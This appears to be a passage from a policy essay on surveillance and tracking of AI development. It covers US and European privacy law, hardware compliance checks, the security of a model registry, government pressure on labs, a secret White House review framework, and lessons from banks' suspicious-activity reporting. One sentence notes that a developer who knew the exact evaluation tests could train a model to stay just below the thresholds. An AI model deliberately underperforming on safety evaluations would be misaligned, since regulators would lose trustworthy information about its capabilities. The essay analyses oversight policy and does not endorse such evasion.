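The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), argues that faster and broader technological progress can lower the risk, and that a global surveillance state might raise it.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, so harsh surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in a Chinese novel who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and a surveillance system that stopped 90% of attackers would still reduce the number who succeed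 unless it made attackers at least ten times as numerous. Ćirković, who presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's, also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments could restrict the dangerous ones at the source.

Threats to a country have traditionally justified emergency measures. Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that if every uncertain future risk to humanity counts as such a threat, the emergency need never end, and a small security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. This is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide tracking system, but a weaker one to a law that has a narrow purpose and expires unless a legislature renews it.

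The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but finds Bostrom's remedy nearly Orwellian. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether anyone could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do. He sees obvious improvements to try, because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, no competition and no division of work among people with different motives, but he doesn't offer a finished design.

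### Watching chips, code and conversations

A tracking system that covered individuals would have to monitor home computers, because gaming cards can run capable models. Officials would need to keep a register of the cards' owners and require software on each machine to record what it ran. Examining code would expose unfinished work and trade secrets. Reading conversations would reveal the most, because people ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

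Tracking large data centres raises much smaller privacy concerns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips. Rules for those chips would affect very few computer owners, but they would also miss people who fine-tune small open-weight models at home. Tracking those people would intrude most on privacy, and the other methods of tracking also work least well for them.

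### What the law allows in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. In 2001 the Supreme Court applied this rule to officers who had pointed a heat scanner at a house to look for cannabis lamps. Officers who used a similar device to look for a rack of graphics chips in a home would probably need a warrant too.

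Electricity data also has some legal protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that an Illinois city was conducting a search when its meters recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the search because the city wasn't looking for crimes, but warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change its conclusion. The training detector described earlier needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as the city's meters took.

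Records held by a company have traditionally had less protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers had no Fourth Amendment right to keep the government from seeing their bank records. In 2018 it limited that principle by requiring a warrant for a week or more of phone location data. Courts have not settled how far the 2018 ruling protects conversations with an AI model. The amendment restrains only the government, so a provider may scan its own service. But if a law forced every provider to search conversations for the police, courts might treat the providers as agents of the state.

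Businesses also have rights against government searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral official. The Court has recognised only four industries as so closely regulated that looser inspection rules apply: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. Unless AI joined that list, inspectors would generally need a warrant to enter a private data centre without consent, though a warrant for a routine inspection is easier to get than one for a criminal search.

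Limits on AI research also raise free speech problems. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. In their view, making AI research classified is a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs), which American courts rarely allow.

### What the law allows in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments interfere with private life only where the interference is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court later allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against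 a Russian law that required the messaging service Telegram to be able to decrypt users' messages, partly because this would weaken encryption for everyone.

A law requiring AI providers to keep every conversation permanently for the police, even when the user isn't suspected of a crime, would be hard to defend in European courts. A duty on a few large companies to report their training runs would be much easier to defend.

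### Showing only whether someone broke a rule

Engineers could reduce the intrusion by designing checks that give inspectors an answer without the data behind it. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP. Each chip would keep a tamper-resistant count of its operations. A program that both the owner and the inspectors had read would add up the counts inside a sealed part of the computer and compare the total with the limit. It would then produce a signed message containing only "under" or "over". Inspectors would not see the model, its data or the exact total.

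O'Gara and colleagues describe similar reports on the data and techniques a developer used. American law has a rough precedent for narrow checks in its treatment of drug-detection dogs. The Supreme Court has held that a sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only whether the car contains contraband. But it held that police did conduct a search when they brought a dog to the front door of a house. Judges may not treat a computer program the same way as a dog, but the reasoning suggests that a narrow check has a better chance in court than a broad one.

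These checks need chips more secure than today's and a rule that a machine can test. A machine can't test whether someone is obeying a ban on weapons use. Whoever controls the program could also change what it checks for, for example by updating a chip that reports large training runs so that it reports banned political material. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments suppress legitimate activity. Chip owners could guard against this by accepting only updates that independent reviewers had examined in public.

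### A registry worth stealing

Companies have a practical objection to handing over more information, which is that thieves could use it. A thief who obtained a registry of the most capable AI systems would learn which models were worth stealing, where they ran and perhaps how their owners protected them. Results from dangerous-capability tests would be especially useful, since they would show which model gave the best help with a weapon.

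Governments have lost sensitive records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In January 2024 intruders got into the federal system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. Officials found no evidence of copying, but warned the plants that the intruders might have seen the files.

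Much of a basic registry would not be secret, however. Epoch AI already maps large data centres publicly, and the states that register developers mainly ask for names and owners. An agency could keep that list and leave test results and security plans with the companies, where inspectors could read them when needed. It could store a hash of each document, so that a company could not later change the original unnoticed. This would slow down investigations, but anyone who broke into the agency would find little of use.

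Pre-release reviews are riskier because the government may hold the model itself. The voluntary framework was supposed to set cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for the review period, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published those requirements, so outsiders can't judge whether they are adequate.

### A government that tracks others and arms itself

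States are the largest buyers of weapons, and the reporting laws mostly exempt states' military work. A government could use tracking to learn what every private laboratory can do, pressure those laboratories for access, and develop AI weapons that nobody outside the government tracks. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) treats state surveillance as a threat to liberal democracy in its own right, because officials may act on what they learn about citizens.

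The concern about pressure became more concrete after President Trump's June 2026 order, which described model reviews as voluntary. Within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The foundation calls this involuntary licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress takes much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

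The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that an administration able to delay a model's release could demand changes to what the model is allowed to output. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that had no legal basis. But that protection only helps companies willing to sue, and a company that loses revenue each day its model stays off the market may prefer to give in.

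Leaving private AI untracked, though, would make it easier for the leaders of AI companies to seize power, and it would not disarm the state. It would be better to separate the tracking body from anyone who could gain by misusing the information it collects. A civilian agency with no power to buy weapons or direct the police could hold the reports, and a court could decide when anyone else may read them. Legislators could also require government laboratories to report to a committee of legislators with security clearance, so that secret military work would still have oversight.

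### Do the rules favour large companies?

A large AI company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in sales. A $5 million annual compliance bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. The larger company may even welcome tracking rules, and it can afford to help write them. When a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees as a result, economists call it regulatory capture.

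The compute and revenue thresholds in state laws are partly meant to prevent this, and they spare most small firms. But they don't help a small firm that can't find out what the rules are. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the White House framework are the big ones.

### The argument over the unpublished framework

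The White House told companies in early August that it would not publish the framework, and critics who disagree with each other about most AI policy objected. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared it with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the "de facto licensing regime" would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

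Nolan found that smaller laboratories feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Axios reports in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that even the companies at the briefing could not photograph or scan the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that by September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the document's release.

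The government has said little in reply. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete and that officials were talking to "many more" companies than the three largest laboratories. The official also said that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, then sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Among other grounds, officials cited the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August remark.

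Officials have a reasonable case for keeping part of such a framework secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests and thresholds could train a model to stay just below them. But Trump's order already provides for classifying the tests and thresholds separately, so officials could publish who reviews a model, how the reviewers protect it and how a company can appeal, without revealing them.

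### What banks' reports suggest

Carson's comparison with banking is also useful because banks already run the kind of mass-reporting system that some people want for AI. American financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. They filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, or roughly 12,600 a day.

Few of these seem to lead directly to an investigation. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017. They employed more than 14,000 people on this kind of compliance. Among banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports prompted a follow-up request from law enforcement. Applying that median to all 19 gives a rough picture:

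| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts that the banks reviewed** | About 16 million | 100% |
| **Suspicious activity reports filed** | About 640,000 | 4% |
| **Follow-up by law enforcement, at 4% of reports** | About 26,000 | 0.16% |

The banks' lobby has an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful. Follow-up requests also understate how much investigators use the reports, because agents can search the national database without telling the bank, and a report that looks useless today may identify a suspect's partner five years later. However, the 4% also includes follow-up requests that led nowhere.

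Banks can face large penalties for missing a criminal and almost none for reporting an innocent customer, so they report when in doubt. They may also close the account of a customer who keeps triggering alerts, and the law forbids them to reveal that they filed a report. AI providers under a similar reporting duty would have the same incentives, and a virologist might lose access to several models without learning why.

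The archive can leak. A Treasury official gave a journalist more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports, and in 2020 news organisations around the world used them for stories on money laundering. The stories exposed failures by banks, but the reports also named people who had not been charged with a crime.

Weapon-builders are also much rarer than money launderers. The detector in the earlier example flagged about a million innocent people and 99 weapon-builders. If reviewers passed on 4% of those flags, as the banks did with their alerts, the police would receive about 40,000 reports. Even if those reports included all 99 weapon-builders, only about one in 400 would be about a weapon-builder.

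By contrast, investigators could read all 200 or so referrals that OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026. A legal duty to report would work better if it kept the numbers near that level by requiring human review first, and evidence of a weapon as well as an unusual question. The agency receiving the reports could tell each provider which ones were useful. It could also check a random sample of the cases that providers chose not to report, since otherwise a company could keep its numbers low by not looking for cases.
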